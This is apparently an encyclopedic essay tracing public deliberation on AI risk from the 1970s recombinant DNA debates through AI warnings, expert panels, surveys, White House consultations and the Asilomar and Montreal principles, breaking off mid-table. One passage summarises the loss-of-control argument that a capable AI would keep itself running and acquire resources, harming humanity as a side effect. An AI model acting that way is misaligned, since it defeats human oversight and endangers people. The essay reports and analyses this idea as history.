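# Public deliberation on AI risk, before and after deployment, from the 2010s to 2026

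## What counts as before and after

Public deliberation on AI risk is informed discussion of what artificial intelligence companies should build and release and what governments should allow. It is open to people outside the field and outside those companies. The risks range from fraud and biased decisions to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some researchers were already warning of the most serious of these risks in the early 2010s. Most people first used a general-purpose AI system about a decade later, after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The international summits on AI safety came after that.

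Some people conclude from that sequence that the debate began ten years early, while others conclude that nobody asked the public until the product was already on people's phones. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a debate, what counts as deployment, and which system is in question.

### Discussion, attention, consultation, deliberation

Expert discussion takes place in journals, at conferences and inside companies. It can run for years and reach sound conclusions without outsiders noticing. Public attention is how much those outsiders notice an issue, which researchers estimate by counting news stories or by polling. A frightening headline raises it even if no reader weighs any evidence. A consultation is a formal request for views by a government, an international body or a company before it makes a decision. Respondents usually choose themselves and write separately, without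 having to consider one another's views. The body that asked is often free to use or ignore the answers.

Public deliberation is more demanding because outsiders have to take part, learn enough to judge, and argue the matter through with people who disagree. Its most formal version is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 such assemblies and similar forums worldwide. A report by the group Connected by Data, which The Living Library summarises, offers five designs for assemblies on AI.

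A public meeting, public attention and deliberation can each happen without the others. In February 1976 Harvard held a public meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about a new gene-splicing laboratory, because the city's construction permits required one. Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Harvard announced the meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages as a plan to "renovate" space for work on cells and viruses, without mentioning gene splicing, and that few people came. The meeting was formal, open and early, but a dispute already under way among Harvard's biologists did not come up. In June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, drew public attention to the laboratory. Deliberation began only when the mayor, who had read the story, called hearings.

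### Deployment, and before what

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, and it tends to happen in stages. In internal deployment, a developer uses its own model, perhaps to write software or run experiments, before or without a public release. In a limited release, selected customers or testers get access. In a public release, anyone can use the system. Sometimes anyone can also download it, and then the developer cannot take it back. Months may pass between stages, and outsiders may not know that internal use has begun.

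Which stage of deployment matters depends on the risk. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does most of its harm once patients can use it, so a debate before the public release is in time. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control starts with internal deployment, so a debate timed to the public launch is late.

A claim that debate came before or after deployment is meaningful only if the person making it says which system, which stage and which risk they mean. The debate that broke out in 2023 came after ChatGPT but before every more capable system that companies have released since, so it was both too late and in time. Developers always have the excuse that the debate precedes the next model. The policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems so that society can learn from using them, comes close to making that excuse a principle. Critics can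 always complain that the debate came too late, because some earlier system was already in use.

### Three dates

With the object fixed, three dates make one case comparable with another:

- the first public warning, when someone described the risk where people outside the field could come across it;
- the first deployment, at the stage where the risk begins;
- the first public deliberation able to change the outcome.

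Most of the difficulty is in the words "able to change the outcome". The decision must still be open, and whoever will make it must have some obligation, legal or political, to respond to the participants' conclusions. If a panel could have stopped a project but approved it, the public still deliberated in time. In many well-run exercises, the decision-makers have no such obligation. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, an article about proposals to alter the climate deliberately, describes official efforts to open up debate on new technologies as typically "disconnected from any policy or scientific response".

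### A worked example: recombinant DNA

Scientists often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model of acting early. It dealt with recombinant DNA, which biologists make by splicing together DNA from different organisms.

In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object privately to a planned experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Pollack feared that the virus's genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put spliced DNA carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the DNA copied itself and the gene worked. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first cloning experiment.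 Biologists who heard about the new technique at a conference that June voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, and the journal *Science* printed their letter in September. The letter can fairly be considered the first public warning about laboratory hazards, and it came shortly after the first laboratory use.

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the participants approved a provisional statement on a hurried last morning, with four or five voting against it. The statement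 allowed work to resume with safeguards graded by risk, but deferred some experiments. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of such research, adopted it as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

So the meeting changed the outcome, about a decade before products of the technique became common, which Berg and Singer date to the mid-1980s. It was also closed, and Berg had the final say over the invitations. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the end, so no reader could respond while the question was still open. On the third day participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, who wanted the suspension to continue until the public had a way to take part. Fredrickson records no formal discussion of the letter. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports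 that a Wisconsin man named Kenneth Quade had written to Berg that same month to remind him that scientists had themselves urged the public to start discussing the ethics and politics of genetic engineering.

The organisers deliberately left those subjects off the agenda. Berg and Singer give two reasons, the shortage of time and a judgement that it was "premature" to consider such speculative applications. Fear of the public also played some part. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg on the worry that open debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) argued that the scientists had earned trust by raising the alarm against their own interests and letting the press watch them quarrel. He also wrote that the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. Critics describe the meeting in much the same way, but with less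 approval. An essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, locates the conference's legacy in its model of scientific self-regulation more than in any particular rule. *Governing with public engagement* supports a kinder reading, in which the advisory committees that grew out of Asilomar gave the public a chance to comment on new uses of gene transfer in people, though only after the conference.

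The best-known candidate for the third date comes from Cambridge, although Ann Arbor, Michigan, had taken up the regulation of recombinant DNA earlier. After the *Phoenix* story, Mayor Alfred Vellucci held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976 that filled the council chamber. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the halt covered only experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment, while Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant work in the city. The council had the power to impose either halt because Massachusetts law let cities forbid activities that endangered public health.

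The council also asked for a review board, and in August the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). He picked residents, among them a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. He had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones in dispute and most had a settled view or an interest in the answer. Because he chose the members, the board was not a citizens' assembly in the strict sense. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research, and they met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury. In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the NIH's. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*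 reports that the council voted to make those conditions law. The National Library of Medicine says that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but that cannot be right about Cambridge.

The Cambridge hearings opened nearly three years after the first public warning and about as long after the first experiments. They were late for laboratory use of the technique in general, but in time for Harvard's planned laboratory and the biotechnology companies that later came to the city.

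### Collingridge's dilemma

Five years after Asilomar, David Collingridge gave the general problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what those effects are while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. Early on, a technology is easy to alter or abandon, but nobody can confidently predict its effects. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become "so much part of the whole economic and social fabric" that it is very hard to control (preface, quoted in *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing*).

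*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the loss of control over time to the people and institutions that adapt to a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. Firms invest, workers train, and customers come to depend on the product, so each has something to lose from a change of course. These interests can form very early. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the voluntary halt and three months before Asilomar.

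Recombinant DNA also suggests a partial way around the dilemma. The first rules were strict, and regulators loosened them as evidence came in. Starting strict has little downside if the rules are easy to relax, whereas tightening loose rules later means fighting everyone who has adapted to them. But the episode can't show whether early caution would have caught a real danger, because the danger never appeared. Berg and Singer counted millions of experiments in twenty years, with no documented harm to public health. Fredrickson thought it unfair to hold this against the conference, since the participants had to decide based on what they knew in 1975.

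### The case for asking early, and the objection

If experts cannot foresee the effects, one response is to involve more people sooner. Social scientists call this upstream engagement. It means discussion among the people affected, early in research and development and "in advance of significant applications or social controversy", according to a definition quoted in *Public engagement with science*. Marris and Rose (2010), in *Open Engagement*, distinguish the reasons people give for it. Some believe people have a right to take part in decisions they will live with, often about research their taxes paid for. Some hope to build trust and avoid conflict. Others expect better decisions, because users and neighbours ask how a technology will behave outside the laboratory.

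These reasons can conflict. Someone who mainly wants a technology to be accepted may be content with a discussion that changes nothing, which a believer in the right to take part would call a sham. Still, Cambridge gives some support to the hope that discussion builds trust. Scheffler argues that the city's rules helped the biotechnology industry to settle there, because companies could plan around a known local regulation more easily than around an unpredictable public reaction. The "crippling restrictions" were not imposed, and Berg and Singer themselves later credited the public discussion with producing a consensus for the measured approach that many scientists wanted.

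The objection is that people cannot usefully discuss what does not yet exist. They will argue about science fiction or whichever danger is most vivid, and may restrict something harmless. Berg thought the wider questions about genetic engineering should wait until they were "imminent and estimable". The 1970s partly support him, since much of the public fear was of epidemics that never came. But his rule is subject to Collingridge's dilemma. By the time experts can estimate an effect well, the technology behind it is often already in use, and people with a stake in it are taking part in the discussion.

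The strength of the objection depends on what the public is asked to decide. Forecasting how an unbuilt technology will behave is hard for anyone, including a panel of residents. Other questions need no forecast, such as who should bear a risk that experts cannot agree on, how much proof of safety to demand, and who should check that a laboratory keeps its promises. The Cambridge board took up questions of this kind. It asked for proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt" and declined to rule on the philosophical issues of genetic engineering, which its members considered outside their remit.

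## Warnings before there were products, up to 2016

Warnings that machines might escape human control are about as old as the electronic computer, and some of the earliest were addressed to the general public. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave two talks on BBC radio. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes him telling listeners that the danger from machines more intelligent than people was "remote but not astronomically remote", and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had attacked the idea of thinking machines in a 1949 lecture. He thought such talk eroded religious belief and served harmful political dogmas, and he joined Turing in a BBC broadcast in January 1952. The public could therefore hear both sides, but Turing proposed no rule or safeguard for them to decide on.

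The mathematician Norbert Wiener addressed timing more directly. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed out that a draughts program could already beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. He argued that machines act faster than people can work out what they are doing, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, and he wanted people to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really had. His argument resembles Collingridge's dilemma, set out twenty years later, but Wiener attributed the delay to the machine's speed and Collingridge to the interests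 that grow up around it. Wiener had also tried to reach newspaper readers. The New York Times invited him to summarise his views in 1949, but the resulting essay, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), went unpublished, and a scholar found it in an archive in 2012.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, proposed that there should eventually be only one machine more intelligent than people, under the control of the United Nations, because rival machines might come into conflict. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better machine, and so on. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine,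 Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote his conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Good still held that human survival depended on building the machine early.

The most drastic request came from Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an article in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) asked for "relinquishment", which meant giving up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, because companies were doing the work for profit and would want to keep it secret. In a reply that October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) considered the technologies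 inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy's article drew a lot of attention, but no government took up relinquishment.

### The panel of 2008–09

The AI field's first organised response came from its main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly to address concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent sceptics. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

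The choice of place was partly symbolic, but Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a moratorium, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own scientists often found disappointing. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but it saw value in research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. The group that studied control suggested outreach to explain to the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. Upstream engagement, in the sense of the previous section, would instead have asked people what they thought.

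Two other groups on the panel had more concrete worries. One considered how criminals or hostile governments might use AI to make malware that learns, or to study individuals over long periods and then act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case and wanted defensive research to start before one occurred. The other group asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unexpected damage, and how people would be affected by living with machines that seem to care about them but feel nothing. These questions did not depend on any forecast of superhuman intelligence, and a panel of residents could have discussed them in 2009.

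Conference-goers in Pasadena heard the panel's highlights on 15 July, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), the field's main international conference. The general public heard ten days later, when the New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article opened with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by progress and debating limits on research that might lead to loss of control. Further down, it explained that they generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence and worried more about crime, jobs and machines that kill, so the headline alone gave roughly the opposite impression from the one the panel wanted to convey.

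*The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist, said the front-page article read a bit like "a bad science fiction story". It also reported the views of David McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on control. Despite the panel's overall scepticism, McAllester thought that computers could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually.

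The newspaper also spoke to Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting. He advised scientists to engage the public before the sides became entrenched, as they had over genetically modified food. In 1975 he had thought it premature to discuss the wider uses of his own technique. The AI panel took no formal steps to follow his advice. Its main legacy was another expert body, the One Hundred Year Study at Stanford University, which Horvitz (2014) traces back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

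### 2014 and 2015

Selman, the panel's co-chair, recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the field saw no great urgency and felt that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were alarmist. About five years later, a good fraction of researchers thought differently. Selman says the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

Warnings about AI reached a mass audience in the spring of 2014. On 1 May the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, which the physicist wrote with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A film about a superintelligent machine prompted the article. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit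 institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and asked readers to consider what could be done now to improve the odds.

*Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, followed that summer. His argument does not need a machine that hates people. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a short article of December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the reasoning that he and Bostrom shared:

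- People will give a very capable system goals, and human values are hard to pin down, so the goals may not match what people want.
- Whatever its goal, such a system has reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed.
- It could therefore destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing its task.

Both men expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination, so the work should begin early. Bostrom wanted capable people to solve the control problem before anyone could build the machine, and wanted developers to commit to using it for the benefit of all humanity. BioEdge, a bioethics newsletter, describes Bostrom's book as a bestseller endorsed by Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and quotes its comparison of humans to "small children playing with a bomb".

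In October 2014, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", the phrase that most people remember. He also said that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. Asking governments to act was unusual in 2014, when the scientists and Bostrom were mainly asking for research. In December Hawking told the BBC that AI would leave humans "superseded". *Mocking AI Panic*, an article from 2015, points out that Turing had used the same word on the radio in 1951.

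In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, brought academics and people from AI companies together in Puerto Rico. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, so the meeting was more closed than Asilomar in 1975. Its public output was an open letter on research priorities, which thousands of people eventually signed. The letter was hopeful in tone, recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and named the 2008–09 panel as a forerunner. It did not call for regulation, a pause or a public inquiry.

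Musk gave the institute $10 million within days, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, most of them technical and some on law, economics and policy. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, then a non-profit, because they wanted a leading laboratory that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In 2016 Russell opened a centre at Berkeley for research on AI that stays compatible with human aims.

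Most of the people who gave warnings had asked for research, and by that measure they succeeded. But nobody had asked the public how to respond to the risk, and the choice mattered. Good had argued in 1965 that a dangerous machine should be built early. OpenAI's founders drew a milder conclusion of the same kind, that people worried about AI should build it themselves, and seven years later their laboratory released ChatGPT. Someone who shared the worry could just as reasonably have concluded, as Joy did, that nobody should build it.

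### The sceptics

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars could become a real problem one day, but nobody has landed there, so a planner today cannot know what a settlement will look like or which remedies it will need. Planning now would probably be useless, and it would take effort away from problems people already have. Ng thought job loss was one of those problems.

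The record of past forecasts partly supports Ng. The machine Good predicted had not arrived in 1978, and Muehlhauser himself called AI scientists' record at prediction "mixed at best". Ng's position is also close to Berg's old rule of waiting until the effects are imminent.

Whether Ng's comparison holds depends on how long the preparation takes and how much of it people can do without knowing the design. If making advanced AI safe takes thirty years, a society that starts five years before the machine arrives will be too late, even if Ng was right in 2015 that the machine was distant. His argument is strongest against detailed engineering for a system nobody can describe. It is weaker against deciding in advance who may release a powerful system and what they must prove first, since those questions would arise for almost any design.

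The press tended to present the debate over AI risk as a dispute between celebrities and experts. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, complained that many stories set Musk, Hawking and Gates against the same few researchers, usually Ng and Yann LeCun, and ended there. It responded by listing AI researchers who did take the risk seriously.

In 2016 Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what the experts thought by asking them. He wrote to fellows of AAAI, an honour for senior researchers, and asked when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives 80 responses, a rate of 41 per cent:

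| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He reported that 92.5 per cent of these researchers placed superintelligence beyond that horizon, and concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

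The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from the answers whether experts saw a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, though he was one of the best-known people worried about AI. Dafoe and Russell added that the same results could have carried the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence inevitable. They argued that people take climate change seriously even though its worst effects are decades off, and that an engineer who studies reactor meltdowns is not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity.

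They also cited figures on the question that Etzioni had skipped. Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Only 29 of the hundred had replied, though, and the averages from the same survey seem much less alarming. Muehlhauser reported that respondents gave, on average, an 8 per cent probability to existential catastrophe and 40 per cent to an outcome that was good on balance.

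Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he stood by the value of his data. The data show that senior researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon, which Bostrom did not dispute. They are not evidence about whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and Dafoe and Russell clearly had the stronger argument on that question. Both sides assumed that the opinions to count were those of AI researchers, and the larger surveys of the field that followed rested on the same assumption.

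### What newspaper readers saw

The best evidence of how much of this reached the public comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by Fast and Horvitz (2017). They collected the more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism about its future, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it. Horvitz had chaired the 2008–09 panel, and the list drew partly on the panel's work.

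Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the industry failed to deliver what it had promised, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz note that the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about the panel came just before the rise, but they do not claim to know what caused it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years, even after the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

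The share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study, though from a very low starting point. Ethical concerns, fears for jobs and hopes for health care also grew. Over the thirty years, the researchers found only 231 mentions of loss of control, an average of fewer than eight a year in one of the world's most closely read newspapers.

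Even that number is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one in five of the paragraphs it flagged did not express that concern. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases, so they accepted the looser rule. One of their examples of the growing fear is the opening sentence of the 2009 report on the panel, though most of the panel's members did not share that fear.

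A newspaper's coverage is an imperfect guide to what its readers think, and a worse one to what other people think. Fast and Horvitz therefore trained a program on the workers' ratings and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a large online forum. The share of AI posts mentioning loss of control followed the newspaper's trend. This suggests that ordinary internet users were talking about the subject more, though Reddit's users did not represent the whole public either. Opinion polls were rare, and the few that Fast and Horvitz cite also found more optimism than pessimism but rising worry about jobs and human survival.

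### Deliberation, or an overheard discussion

This was arguably timely public deliberation. The warnings had been public since 1951, and anyone could buy Bostrom's book, sign the Puerto Rico letter or read Etzioni and his critics in a magazine years before a general-purpose AI product existed. The arguments were often good. Wiener's point about purposes and Bostrom's about side effects, for example, did not depend on the technology of their day.

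Outsiders had no place to argue the matter through and affect a decision. The meetings at Asilomar and in Puerto Rico were private, and donors and founders decided which research to pay for and which laboratories to start. Public review could have begun before there was a finished product. Cambridge's review board had considered a planned laboratory in 1976, and by the end of 2015 there were planned AI laboratories with names, budgets and stated aims, although nobody had yet designed ChatGPT for a city council to vote on. No official body held hearings on these laboratories, and Americans were not formally invited to comment on AI policy until the White House workshops of 2016.

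So the public mostly heard the expert discussion second-hand, and inaccurately. The 2009 newspaper report put the panel's worries in the headline and its scepticism further down. In 2016 Dafoe and Russell still had to point out that Bostrom had never claimed a breakthrough was near. For AI that was already in use, public discussion came after deployment. By the time the news organisation ProPublica reported in May 2016 on racial bias in software that American courts used to assess defendants, judges had been relying on such scores for years.

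## Expert principles and the first official consultations, 2016 to 2021

### The White House process of 2016

The first White House workshop on AI opened in Seattle on 24 May 2016, the day after ProPublica published its findings on courtroom software. It covered law and governance, and four more workshops followed by 7 July, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the resulting report, puts total attendance at more than 2,000, with over 3,500 others watching the Washington workshop online.

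On 27 June the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also issued a request for information, the usual way for an American agency to invite written comments. According to JD Supra's *Calling All Robot Enthusiasts*, it asked about law, public benefit, safety and control, the economy, and gaps in research. Anyone could reply by 22 July, but the office would not consider answers longer than 2,000 words. It received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profits and companies, and Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in *Public Input and Next Steps* that the office was publishing them.

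Most commenters opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice "at this time". They thought agencies could adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety. The commenters were self-selected, so their consensus is weak evidence of what Americans in general wanted.

The report, published on 12 October, openly discussed long-term risk, including an intelligence explosion and the fear that humans could lose control of their destiny or die out. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One of its two reasons was that the council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI able to match a person across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. The covering letter called such AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at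 least an even chance by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036.

The council's other reason, which did not depend on dates, was that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused, and pay for research on the longer-term ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Muehlhauser had worked, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

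The argument works for research funding, which is worthwhile whether or not the fears are right. It works less well for measures that take years to set up and matter mostly if the fears are right, such as a duty on laboratories to disclose what they are building. The council nearly recognized this problem. It noted that companies still published most of their basic research, and that monitoring would become harder if competition made them secretive. But it only asked industry to keep officials informed and did not propose requiring it.

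According to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, President Obama told *Wired* that most people were worried about losing their jobs to a machine and few about the singularity. The process had not asked a representative group, though he may well have been right.

The next administration asked for comments again in autumn 2018, for one month and on the narrower subject of updating the federal plan for AI research. NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research, recorded replies from industry, universities and the private sector in *AI RFI Responses 2018* (2018). According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a paper from the national security commission on AI (NSCAI), the revised plan of June 2019 largely kept the 2016 version and added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies. Neither request put a specific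 decision to the public, such as whether developers should need a licence before releasing some kinds of system.

### Asilomar and Montreal

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a sequel to its Puerto Rico meeting, this time at Asilomar. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants and called them "a select group". The attendees listed in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) include Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Ng, LeCun and Etzioni also came, as did two campaigners from human rights and civil liberties groups. Elon Musk spoke and helped pay for the event. The organisers published recordings only with each speaker's approval but expected to post nearly all of them, which would let outsiders watch the meeting afterwards but not take part.

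The meeting produced 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains the method. The organisers compiled a list from existing reports, surveyed the participants and revised the list. Small groups at the conference then rewrote the principles, sometimes producing several competing versions of the same one. Finally, the organisers polled the participants on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

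The last five of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern the long term. They include calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact, and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. A gathering that included the heads of the leading laboratories put these concerns in writing three months after the White House had set them aside.

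A 90 per cent rule favours wording that few people can object to. The fifth principle, for example, says that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it does not say who would judge whether a team had done so or what would happen next. Even mild wording drew reservations from Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He accepted the principle that warns against assuming a ceiling on AI's abilities, but feared it would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

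In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped the principles would serve as "aspirational goals" and give people something to discuss. The following year, the California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) expressed support for all 23 as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reports that the state senate passed the resolution unanimously. Elected politicians had now endorsed a text on existential risk, but the endorsement imposed no obligations. The committee analysis of a later resolution, the California State Assembly's *ACR 96*, states that the principles are not legally binding.

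The Montreal process was much closer to public deliberation. In November 2017 the Université de Montréal published a preliminary list of seven values, written by experts, and then consulted the public on it. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 residents, experts and representatives of organisations. Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* shows that many events were held in public libraries, and others at a museum and a Haitian community centre. According to openparliament.ca, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the project, told Canada's parliament that public research bodies had supported it and that it had also held events in Paris and Brussels.

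Each workshop began with an explanation of AI and its ethical problems. Groups of five to eight people, with a facilitator, then discussed a scenario set in 2025 and proposed what should be done. In one scenario, a classroom system called AlterEgo detects children with learning disabilities, and participants asked whether a child would have to live with "his profile" throughout school. In another, a robot looks after an elderly woman with dementia and lets her family review every conversation it has with her. The group wondered whether she would want her family to know everything. A third group discussed a refrigerator that reports a family's diet to its health insurer, and wanted Quebec's consumer protection law rewritten.

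The final text, launched on 4 December 2018, had ten principles. Solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability had not been among the original seven values, so the experts' draft changed during the process. Several provisions of the Montréal Declaration (2018) look far-sighted. It states that developers should not create dependence by making machines imitate people in ways that confuse users, and that people should easily be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot. Systems should pass strict tests before they reach the market, even if they are free, and public authorities should have access to those tests. If misuse of a system is likely and would endanger public safety, the declaration considers it prudent to restrict publication of the algorithm. OpenAI faced a similar choice about its language model GPT-2 ten weeks later.

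This is good evidence against the objection that people cannot usefully discuss what does not yet exist. The participants didn't need to know how a chatbot of the 2020s would work to decide that it should not pass itself off as human. But they discussed the scenarios the organisers had written, which were about schools, hospitals, cities, courts and workplaces. The declaration has nothing like Asilomar's clause on existential risk, but that doesn't show that the participants considered the subject and dismissed it.

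The organisers also did not choose participants by lot, so the process probably attracted people who were already interested. And a university cannot oblige a company or a ministry to act. The declaration is, in its own words, an "open guidance document", which people and organisations may sign. According to CIDOB's *Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, it has more than 2,200 signatures from individuals and over 200 from organisations. Robohub's *The Montreal Declaration*, an essay by a supporter, argued that the solutions were political and that the law needed strengthening.

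### Brussels, the OECD and UNESCO

International bodies produced their own texts over the next three years. These bodies included the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

| | EU ethics guidelines | OECD principles | UNESCO recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
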